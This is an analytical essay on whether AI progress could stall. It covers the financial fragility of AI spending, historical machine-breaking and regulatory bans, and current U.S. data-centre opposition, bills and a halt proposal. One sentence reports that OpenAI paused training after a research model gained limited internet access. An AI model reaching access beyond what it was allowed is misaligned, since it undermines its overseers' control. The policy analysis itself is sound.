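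*The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) puts the total at about $4.6 trillion. Zitron starts with the Fed's $3 trillion, then adds $895 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay and $718 billion that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle expect from OpenAI. This sum probably counts some spending twice. If Anthropic promises Google $100 for computing power, and Google promises a landlord $100 for the building that will provide it, the two contracts come to $200, but Google loses only $100 if Anthropic fails to pay. Anthropic can also cancel about half of what it has promised.

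Zitron's point about who pays for AI is stronger. Microsoft earned about $34 billion from AI in its 2026 financial year, about $24 billion of it from OpenAI. Zitron estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic account for 70% to 80% of all AI revenue and demand for computing. Much of their money comes from investments by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. The chain of payments could therefore break if just two companies got into trouble.

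Those two companies need to keep growing. If Anthropic had to pay its $895 billion for computing power evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, which wouldn't cover that even if it had no other costs. If revenue grew another 47% next quarter, as it did in the third, it would pass $90 billion a year. But if revenue levelled off now, the company would probably have to renegotiate or cancel contracts.

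Higher interest rates make this harder. Zitron (2026) notes in *Credit Crunch* that the American government was paying 5.3% on ten-year loans in October 2026. Riskier borrowers have to pay more. For a developer who borrows $8 billion to build a data centre, a rise from 6% to 9% adds $240 million a year in interest. Investors were already nervous about some projects. According to Zitron, $18 billion of debt for Oracle's data centres was trading at 84 cents on the dollar.

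In the same article Zitron doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI could go public and keep raising the money they need. Six weeks later Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). He had also been premature in early 2025, when his *Power Cut* treated Microsoft's cancellation of some data centre leases as a sign of a wider retreat. Investment then rose sharply. These mistakes are good reason to doubt his timing, but they don't show that the industry could survive a year without growth.

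### From falling share prices to slower training

A collapse could begin with a disappointing model, a bad quarter at OpenAI or a further rise in interest rates. Share prices would fall first, which would hurt AI companies that spend more than they earn. They would have to sell a larger stake in the business to raise the same amount, if anyone would invest at all.

Lenders would become cautious soon afterwards. Many developers borrow to build a data centre after a large technology company has signed a lease for it. Insurers, investment funds and other private lenders hold the riskier part of that debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centres and related businesses. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that a sell-off could be worse because investors don't know who holds the risk.

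AI companies short of cash would then try to cut their orders for computing power. Cloud companies would lose the revenue that justified their next data centres and would stop signing leases. Without a lease, a developer can't get a construction loan, so projects that had not broken ground would be cancelled first. Chip orders would fall next, and a year or two later AI companies would have less computing power for training than they had planned.

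AI companies would probably cut training before they cut services, so progress would slow more than the use of AI. A company can postpone a new model, but it loses revenue at once if it stops serving customers.

Existing contracts would delay all of this. Google has committed to about $924 billion of purchases, including $213 billion due within twelve months. Even if it lost confidence in AI tomorrow, it would still receive many of the chips and buildings it has ordered. Take-or-pay contracts make a collapse more expensive for the companies that signed them, but they also keep installed compute growing for a while after investors lose interest. Cloud companies with spare capacity would have good reason to rent it out cheaply, so a laboratory with some money left could train more for each dollar.

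For progress to stop completely, the surviving companies would also have to give up on better models. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all have large businesses apart from AI, and each could still afford research on a much smaller scale than today's. Governments might pay for research too, particularly in the United States and China, since neither would want the other to pull ahead. A halt lasting several years is therefore much less likely than a sharp slowdown, unless money runs short when the technology has also reached a limit, because investors would then have little reason to return.

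The collapse would also reduce measured GDP growth while construction fell, even if people went on using AI as before.

### AI winters and the telecom bust

Funding for AI has collapsed before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a highly critical report for the British government's research council, which then cut support for most AI research in the country. The American military reduced its funding around the same time. Money returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules written down by specialists. These programs were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their authors had not foreseen. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, because ordinary computers had become cheaper and just as good.

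Researchers call these periods *AI winters*. Some lines of work stopped for years, but the field did not. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation, the method that still trains neural networks. In the 1990s banks began using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. Small groups with little money made these advances, which supports the view that ideas can survive a funding collapse. But neural networks became a large industry only after 2012, when researchers had much more data and computing power. A long winter today could likewise delay large-scale tests of good ideas.

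The main difference is that earlier AI had few paying customers, so most of its funding disappeared when governments and a few companies changed their minds. Today's models earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Customers would keep paying for them after a crash, and some of that money could fund research.

The telecom bust of 2001 is a closer comparison. After the United States deregulated the industry in 1996, companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Share prices fell from 2000. Global Crossing, which had built an international network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and the much larger WorldCom followed in July, with most of the new fibre still unused.

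The Federal Reserve makes the same comparison and says AI investment may soon grow faster than telecom investment did in the 1990s, according to the Chinese news report *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). It adds that the largest cloud companies' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026. Many of the telecom companies had no comparable business to support them. The smaller data centre developers and the AI companies themselves resemble those telecom companies more closely than Alphabet or Microsoft does.

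The bust ruined many investors, but the cables stayed in the ground and internet traffic kept growing. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, a tiny fraction of what the network had cost. New owners who had paid so little could sell capacity cheaply, which helped make online video affordable. YouTube started in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007.

Fibre can last for decades, but AI chips wear out or become uneconomic much sooner. The buildings and power connections would last longer than the chips, and the trained models would last longest, since anyone with a copy can run them on whatever chips are available. After a crash on the scale of 2001, firms could therefore keep adopting existing models, perhaps at lower prices.

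## When resistance has stopped a technology

People have sometimes stopped a technology that worked and had financial backing. The Luddites famously tried this and failed. Farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in 1830 had more success. Since the 1970s, governments have restrained several technologies far more thoroughly than rioters did.

### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 and sent threatening letters in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. They objected to certain uses of machines, not to technology in general. Stocking makers in Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, had worked on knitting frames for generations, but they objected when employers used wide frames to knit flat cloth that less skilled workers could cut up and sew into cheap stockings. They also wanted employers to restore the old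 piece rates and stop hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. When they attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811, they destroyed the wide frames and left the standard ones alone, according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*.

In Yorkshire the most active Luddites were croppers, skilled men who trimmed woollen cloth with shears weighing 40 to 50 pounds. They attacked the shearing frames that mechanised their job. In Lancashire and Cheshire the main targets were steam-powered looms, and the attacks often merged with food riots. Wartime trade restrictions had closed export markets, and bad harvests had made food expensive. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, considers the trade restrictions and bad harvests a greater threat to the workers than the machines, which were easier to attack.

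Machine-breaking could also take the place of a strike. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called this "collective bargaining by riot". Most stocking makers rented their frames from employers and worked in scattered villages, so strikes were hard to organise, and it was harder still to keep others from taking the work. Breaking a frame stopped production and cost the employer money.

Frame-breaking worked at first. On 11 March 1811 a crowd broke at least 50 frames in the village of Arnold, and two weeks later a meeting of Nottingham hosiers recommended paying the old prices for properly made stockings (Randall 2006, *Engines of Mischief*). The agreement seems to have held through the summer, then collapsed as trade worsened and more employers used wide frames.

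### How the British state answered

The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal and Spain in 1808 to fight Napoleon. It also used spies. In 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Nottingham officials and hosiers set up a £2,000 fund to reward informers. But according to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, although many small employers must have known who they were.

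The decisive confrontation came in Yorkshire in April 1812, when armed guards drove off an attack on Rawfolds Mill and fatally wounded two attackers. Luddites then murdered William Horsfall, who owned another mill. The authorities indicted 64 suspects and hanged 17 men, according to Grace's Guide.

Force was only part of the reason the attacks ended. Binfield also credits the repeal of the trade restrictions, somewhat cheaper food, and concessions on wages and the use of machines.

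### Whether mechanisation slowed

In the spring of 1812, most shearing frames around Leeds went out of use, except in the largest mills, because croppers had destroyed them or owners had disabled them for fear of attack. The effect did not last. The number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817, according to contemporary figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). By then, more than a third of the croppers were out of work.

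Earlier machine-breakers had won longer delays. Protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept the spinning jenny, a machine that spun several threads at once, out of general use there until the late 1780s. After riots in Wiltshire in 1802, some clothiers put off buying cloth-finishing machines. Petitioners said in 1816 that Trowbridge had no such machines during the war, but that their number was now "Increasing Every Day".

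Workers who delayed a technology locally could lose business to places that adopted it. Hobsbawm reports that fear of the weavers is supposed to have kept machines out of Norwich. But the weavers could not frighten manufacturers 150 miles away in Yorkshire. Griffin describes how competition from Yorkshire, which used more machinery, nearly wiped out the cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia.

### The Swing riots

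Threshing separates grain from husks and stalks. English labourers did it by hand with a flail, and could earn half their winter income from it. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking these machines, and the protests spread across much of southern and eastern England. Many threatening letters carried the name "Swing".

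The first men convicted spent only four days in gaol, although the maximum sentence was seven years' transportation. Griffin argues that other labourers took this as approval. By the end of the year rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines and demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief.

Historians had long blamed threshing machines, among many other causes, for the riots. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested this with data on 9,674 parishes. They used farm surveys and newspaper advertisements to find where the machines were, then compared this with records of more than 3,000 incidents. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in the others.

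That comparison alone doesn't show that machines caused riots. For example, farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils, because early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers tended to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with lighter soil had seen no more unrest than others before 1830, but they had more threshing machines and more unrest once the riots began.

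On this method, each recorded threshing machine led to about 6.5 additional riots between 1830 and 1832. Each actual machine's effect must have been much smaller, because most machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of those. If one in nine machines was recorded everywhere, each machine would have led to about 0.7 additional riots, which is still large.

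The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. This part of the evidence is a correlation, but it fits the idea that people resist a machine less when they can find work elsewhere.

Courts sent 644 rioters to prison and transported 505 to Australia, and 19 were hanged. Employers soon took back the wage increases. But in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the early 1840s, and farmers who replaced theirs risked arson. *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier discussion-paper version of the study, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas. The main text of the published article does not include that result, so a delay of about ten years is the safer conclusion.

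Farmers helped the labourers. Threshing provided work in winter, when there was little else to do, and a parish had to support labourers who had no job. A farmer who saved on wages by using a machine could therefore pay more in local taxes. The radical journalist William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, wrote after the riots that threshing machines were hardly profitable. Some farmers left their machines outside for the crowds to destroy, and many magistrates advised farmers to give the machines up, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, reprimanded the magistrates. Hobsbawm thought it impossible to say how much of the success was due to the labourers and how much to employers who had never much wanted the machines.

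### Is resistance usually futile?

Hobsbawm thought that machine-breakers had often protected their wages and had sometimes kept a machine out of a district for years. Most scholars at the time considered the spread of machines inevitable and resistance pointless. He agreed with them that machine-breakers could not have stopped industrial capitalism as a whole.

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that for most of history, rulers who feared unrest had good reason to block machines that replaced workers, and often did. He thinks Britain industrialised first partly because its government sided with inventors. Hobsbawm also stressed the role of the state, which he thought had begun to favour profit-making enterprise over workers' livelihoods after 1660. On this view, the Luddites failed because they faced an unusually determined government, so their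 defeat is a poor guide to what happens where the government is undecided or agrees with the protesters.

Both sides can be right, because they judge resistance over different areas and periods. Protest kept threshing machines out of many English districts for a decade but did not stop their use worldwide.

Timing also hurt the machine-breakers. Employers tended to install machines during booms, when displaced workers could find other jobs, but the large waves of destruction came in slumps. By then, operators had learned to run the machines and owners had come to depend on them. Some of the threshing machines that rioters broke in West Sussex were in an area where such machines had been in use for nearly 40 years.

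### Technologies that governments held back

Opponents have done better since the 1970s, when they could work through regulators, courts and elections.

| Technology | How complete the stop was | How long it lasted | How many countries joined | Would economics have stopped it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | No new orders, but existing reactors kept running | About 30 years, to 2008 | Few; about 30 countries still use nuclear power | Yes, for most new reactors |
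| Nuclear power, Germany | Complete | Since 2023 | Few; Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990 | Not for reactors already running |
| Genetically modified crops, European Union | Almost complete for growing, but not for imports | Since the late 1990s | Most EU members | No |
| Supersonic airliners over land | Complete for civil flights in the US | Since 1973, with an order in 2025 to lift the ban | The US and several European countries | Largely |
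| Cloning to produce a child | No confirmed birth | Since the late 1990s | Dozens have banned it | Possibly, as demand is small |

In the United States, protests against nuclear power coincided with a collapse in the industry's finances. Orders for reactors had nearly stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and construction costs had soared. Opponents added to those costs through lawsuits and stricter safety rules, so the effects of opposition and economics are hard to separate. Opposition was clearly decisive at Shoreham on Long Island, where the utility finished a reactor for about $6 billion. The county and state refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the reactor never entered commercial service.

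Germany is a stronger case because it closed plants that were already built and cheap to run. Nuclear power supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the government shut eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately and set deadlines for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023. The decision followed decades of protest and the rise of a Green party that had already negotiated one phase-out while in government.

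Genetically modified crops are the clearest example of a profitable technology that public opposition stopped, in this case by largely keeping it off European farms. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. It later allowed a few, but its farmers still grow only one, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. Farmers elsewhere plant modified crops on roughly 200 million hectares. Klümper and Qaim (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, found that adopting them raised farmers' profits by 68% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. Profits would have been lower in Europe, where supermarkets had promised customers not to sell the food. The EU still imports millions of tonnes of modified soya to feed its animals.

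Public opposition and poor economics both held back supersonic airliners. In 1964 the American government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how people would react to sonic booms. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land, which removed routes that might have made a larger fleet worth building. Concorde could still fly supersonically over the ocean, but only two airlines ever flew it regularly. It used far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and nobody replaced it when it retired in 2003.

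Scientists announced the first clone of an adult mammal, Dolly the sheep, in 1997, and many governments quickly banned using the method to produce a child. A United Nations declaration against human cloning followed in 2005, but it is not binding, and 34 countries voted against it. The danger was a strong deterrent, because Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Few people wanted a cloned child in any case, and infertile couples had other treatments. Such restraint can fail, as it did with gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited despite a broad consensus against doing so. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

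### Conditions that recur

Nearly all of these cases involve a regulator with the power to refuse permission. A new reactor or modified crop is illegal until the regulator approves it, so its opponents only have to prevent a decision, whereas rioters have to keep breaking machines for as long as employers keep buying them.

Governments can block a technology more easily when it has few sites or suppliers. Nuclear power stations are easy for inspectors to find, and only a handful of companies sold modified seed. For rioters, however, scattered targets can be better. The army could defend a large mill, but it could not post soldiers at every farm with a threshing machine.

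Substitutes make a technology easier to refuse. Germany could burn coal and build wind farms, European farmers could plant ordinary maize, airline passengers could take a slower plane, and farmers in 1830 could go back to the flail. Few voters had to give up anything they already relied on.

Weak commercial demand helped to stop supersonic airliners, cloning and most new American reactors. Opposition also stopped profitable technologies that had willing customers, such as nuclear power in Germany and genetically modified crops, but it had to be stronger and last longer, and other countries kept using them.

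Agreement among countries therefore mainly affects how widely a technology is stopped. Germany's decision did not prevent China from building dozens of reactors, and Europe's rules did not prevent American seed companies from developing new crops. In both cases, some countries gave up using a technology while it kept improving elsewhere. A worldwide halt in progress is much rarer. Supersonic passenger travel came close to one for several decades, but mainly because few airlines wanted the planes.

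Five cases cannot establish how often opposition succeeds, because these technologies are famous for having been held back. A fair count would also include technologies that spread despite protests and those that investors quietly dropped because they expected opposition.

### The power loom

The steam-powered loom is a good test of these conditions because its opponents were many and desperate. Britain had almost 250,000 hand-loom weavers at the peak, around 1810 to 1820, and their wages collapsed in the 1820s, according to Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016).

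Opponents of the power loom had few sites to attack. The Manchester area had 14 factories with about 2,000 power looms in 1818, and 32 factories with 5,732 in 1821, according to an 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook. The number of looms grew by about 42% a year, less than a decade after the Luddite attacks. By 1823 Britain had at least 10,000 power looms. Lancashire weavers broke about 1,000 in three days of riots in 1826, at most a tenth of the total.

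The other conditions were missing. No regulator could refuse a manufacturer permission to install looms, and Parliament had already rejected the weavers' pleas for protection. Demand for cheap cloth was strong. The weavers had no agreement with workers in other regions or countries to stop competitors from mechanising.

Hand weaving also became less competitive as power looms improved. A good hand weaver averaged 65 passes of the shuttle a minute, after allowing for interruptions. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, made only 35 and barely covered its costs. It could compete because factories ran longer hours and employed women at lower wages, and because another new machine prepared the yarn. At that stage a tax or a licensing rule might have kept it out of use for years. By 1836 power looms averaged about 100 passes a minute, and one weaver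 with an assistant could run two of them.

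## Whether today's opposition could halt AI

Opposition to AI grew quickly in the United States in 2026 and mainly targeted data centres. Opponents have won nearly every local vote on them. Those votes decide where companies may build but don't restrict which models they may train.

### What the polls show

A September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). More Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast. Neither party has gained much from this. When asked which would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

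About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Only about half wanted high priority for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

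Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. A company that can't build in Ohio may therefore face less opposition abroad.

### Disliking AI and giving it up

Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still use it every day. More than half of American employees use it at work at least occasionally. Fortune reports that adults under 30 worry more about AI than those over 60, but another AP-NORC study is titled *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption*.

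A vote against a data centre is also a poor test of whether voters would give up AI, because a chatbot works just as well in a town that has banned data centres. The computers that run it can be hundreds of miles away. The town avoids the noise and the strain on its water supply, and loses only some tax revenue and a few jobs.

If AI progress were halted, people would keep the models they already have and give up only better ones, which most voters have never used. When Germany closed its nuclear plants, by contrast, it had to replace the electricity they produced. Voters would lose less from a ban on training new models, at least at first, so the popularity of today's chatbots is only weak protection against one.

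### Ballot measures and moratoria

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 47 local measures about data centres. They approved 33 of the 34 that restricted data centres and rejected all 13 that favoured them, which won an average of 20% of the vote. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports these results from the election site Ballotpedia. Other counts differ. CNBC, for example, counted 41 restrictive measures, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026).

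The group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses. Groups linked to the AI industry spent millions of dollars on the elections, to little effect. Ruddock cautions that statewide races are rarely decided by a single issue, and many voters were thinking mainly about prices.

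Local governments had acted before the election. By early November, researchers at the University of Virginia had found more than 300 local moratoria (temporary bans on new data centres) in force across 45 states. Councils passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, but the researchers had found only 28 for September. Most moratoria last about a year. Many will expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, which will make it clearer whether councils wanted time to write rules or no data centres at all. At least 25 councils have already extended theirs.

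In July, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a moratorium. It covers new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity and will last up to a year, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Hochul has meanwhile promoted the use of AI within the state government. A stricter state bill is now on its way to her desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause in the spring, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for one redevelopment project.

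States have also become less eager to attract data centres. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that 11% of recent data-centre bills offered new or larger incentives, down from 32% in his review a year earlier.

### Proposals in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on building AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. In July the idea had few supporters in Congress, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). After the Democrats won both chambers in November, a group of House members and members-elect renewed the call (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026).

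A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar targets the models themselves and would permanently ban "superintelligence", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

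Of these proposals, only this one could halt AI progress within the United States. It would create a regulator that can refuse permission, which most successful bans of the past relied on. But President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would take the lead, and he remains in office until January 2029. Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A federal pause before 2029 is unlikely unless he changes his mind or an accident changes many other people's minds.

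### Unions and violence

The best-known union victories over AI have limited how employers use it. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in 2024, and their next contract barred fully automated equipment. Neither union tried to stop anyone from developing better models, and a strike couldn't have done so, because their members don't work for AI companies.

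Crowds burned a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco in 2024 and, during protests against immigration raids, several more in Los Angeles in 2025. Waymo temporarily withdrew its cars from the affected part of Los Angeles. Data centres, like the large mills of 1812, are easier to guard than threshing machines scattered across hundreds of farms. Violence is therefore more likely to raise the cost of security than to stop the industry, and it could reduce support for the peaceful opposition.

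### From anger to less AI

Opposition can reduce AI in several ways, with very different effects.

| Route | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | More than 300 local moratoria | Moves construction elsewhere and slows it a little |
| Higher costs | Plans to charge data centres for grid upgrades | Slows construction slightly |
| Liability | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors | Slows some releases and could stop a weak company |
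| Limits on use | Illinois's ban on AI therapy | Stops particular uses while models keep improving |
| Ban on training | The Sanders–Casar bill | Stops training in one country, and may move it to others |

Developers who can't build in one county usually try another, and the same happens between countries. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, developers built in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor instead. New York's moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is a little over 1% of what the four largest cloud companies plan to invest in 2026 alone.

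Moving takes time, however. Suppose that local opposition makes a quarter of the world's new AI computing capacity arrive a year late, every year. Because the capacity added has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the late quarter is only 1/2.5, or 40%, as large as it would have been. The total is then

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85

or 85% of what it would have been without the delays. At the recent rate of growth, the industry would be about two months behind.

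A national moratorium would matter much more. In a 2025 dataset from Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power of the world's known AI supercomputers. Companies would have to build abroad, where they might lack power stations and export licences, or put better chips into their existing American data centres. Progress would probably slow a great deal, but it would not stop.

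Opponents can also make data centres more expensive. New York wants large ones to help pay for the grid, and the senator-elect for Texas wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for them. In Congress, a Senate Democrat blocked a House bill meant to protect households from data centres' energy costs because he thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026).

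Such charges are small compared with the price of the chips. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion including its chips, or $8 billion a year over five years. At $60 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about $0.5 billion a year, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by about 6%. Ending the Texas exemption would add the state's 6.25% sales tax to the price of equipment. A profitable company could pay both, but a developer that relies on borrowed money might cancel a project.

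Lawsuits have cost AI companies more than fines have. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, but that is less than a tenth of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Much larger claims could do more damage. In 1986 the aircraft maker Cessna stopped producing small piston planes, blaming the cost of liability, and resumed only after Congress limited lawsuits over old aircraft in 1994. A disaster that a court blamed on an AI model could similarly make insurance unaffordable, though developers in countries with weaker liability laws would carry on.

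Limits on use are the most direct threat to AI's contribution to growth, although they have attracted less attention than data centres. Illinois banned companies from using AI to provide therapy in 2025, and other professions could ask for the same protection. In the earlier example, full use of today's models would raise output by 4%. If the law kept AI out of a quarter of the suitable work, spread evenly, the gain would fall to 3%. Governments could bring it close to zero only by keeping AI out of nearly all of that work, including routine letters and spreadsheets, where a ban would be almost impossible to enforce.

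### Laws that regulate without halting

The three main state laws on frontier models regulate developers but were not written to stop the models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

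None of these laws caps the computing power used to train a model or requires a developer to get a licence before training. The RAISE Act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws may still make a later halt easier, because regulators will learn who is training the largest models, and an alarming audit could persuade legislators to go further.

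### What a worldwide halt would need

The most detailed plan for a halt is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers at MIRI, a Californian nonprofit, think that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon. They propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions they would need to stop frontier AI on demand. The "Halt" would be a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. It would last until researchers were justifiably confident that they could continue without catastrophe, which might take decades.

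Halting AI would require agreement between governments, at a minimum those of the United States and China. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement limits how large a model either country may train. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", which suggests he is not preparing to stop.

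Inspectors would then need to find the chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, so it is easier to detect than most secret research. Chip makers could report every sale, owners could register where the chips are, and inspectors could count them. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data centre that answers customers' questions by day could train a forbidden model at night, so inspectors would also need trustworthy records of each chip's work. MIRI's agenda lists this problem among some 400 open research questions, which suggests the Off Switch is far from ready.

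An agreement would also need penalties that a powerful country would take seriously, such as losing its supply of chips. A fixed limit on computing power would not stop progress for long. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling 2.5-fold a year, a model trained at the limit after five years would match one trained today with about 100 times as much computing power. In Tadepalli's model, if research effort stopped growing, it would match one trained today with about six times as much. To stop progress altogether, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms, which needs far fewer chips and is much easier to hide.

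MIRI's agenda also describes a world without such an agreement, in which countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. This slowdown would not depend on public opinion. But each country would have to see clearly what the others were building, and sabotage could start a war.

### Models that are already public

Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so with its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers, change it and pass on copies, so no government can recall the weights once they are published.

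Open-weight models would make a ban on using AI very hard to enforce, but they would be less of an obstacle to halting progress. People could improve a published model by training it further on their own data or connecting it to better software, but building a far more capable one would still take a great deal of computing power, which governments can monitor. Still, published models give more groups a starting point for their own research, and MIRI's researchers list this spread as one of the obstacles to a coordinated pause.

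### Short pauses and the cost of a long one

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both pauses were far too short to affect growth, but they show that a leading company can stop and restart a training programme without collapsing.

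A company that paused alone for a year would lose customers to its rivals. Leaders of several AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. A long pause would therefore almost certainly need government involvement.

A pause would also be expensive for investors. A model published in May 2026 estimates that if a two-year international pause began at the start of 2028, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would immediately fall by 27.8%, or about $20 trillion. The model assumes that the pause would cut spending on training by 90% and slow progress to a fifth of its normal speed. Companies would use some of the idle chips to serve customers more cheaply.

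| Group of companies | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 69% | 64% |
| Chip makers | 56% | 50% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | 12% | 1% |

These numbers depend heavily on what investors would expect without a pause. In the model, investors expect economic growth to climb to 30% a year by 2040 if there is no pause, so a pause takes away profits that many economists think would never have existed. The fall also ranges from 19% to 36% depending on how central AI is to growth and how much of its value needs newly trained models. The length of the pause hardly matters, since the fall is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause. The strictness of regulation after the pause matters somewhat more, with falls ranging from 24.5% to 30.3%.

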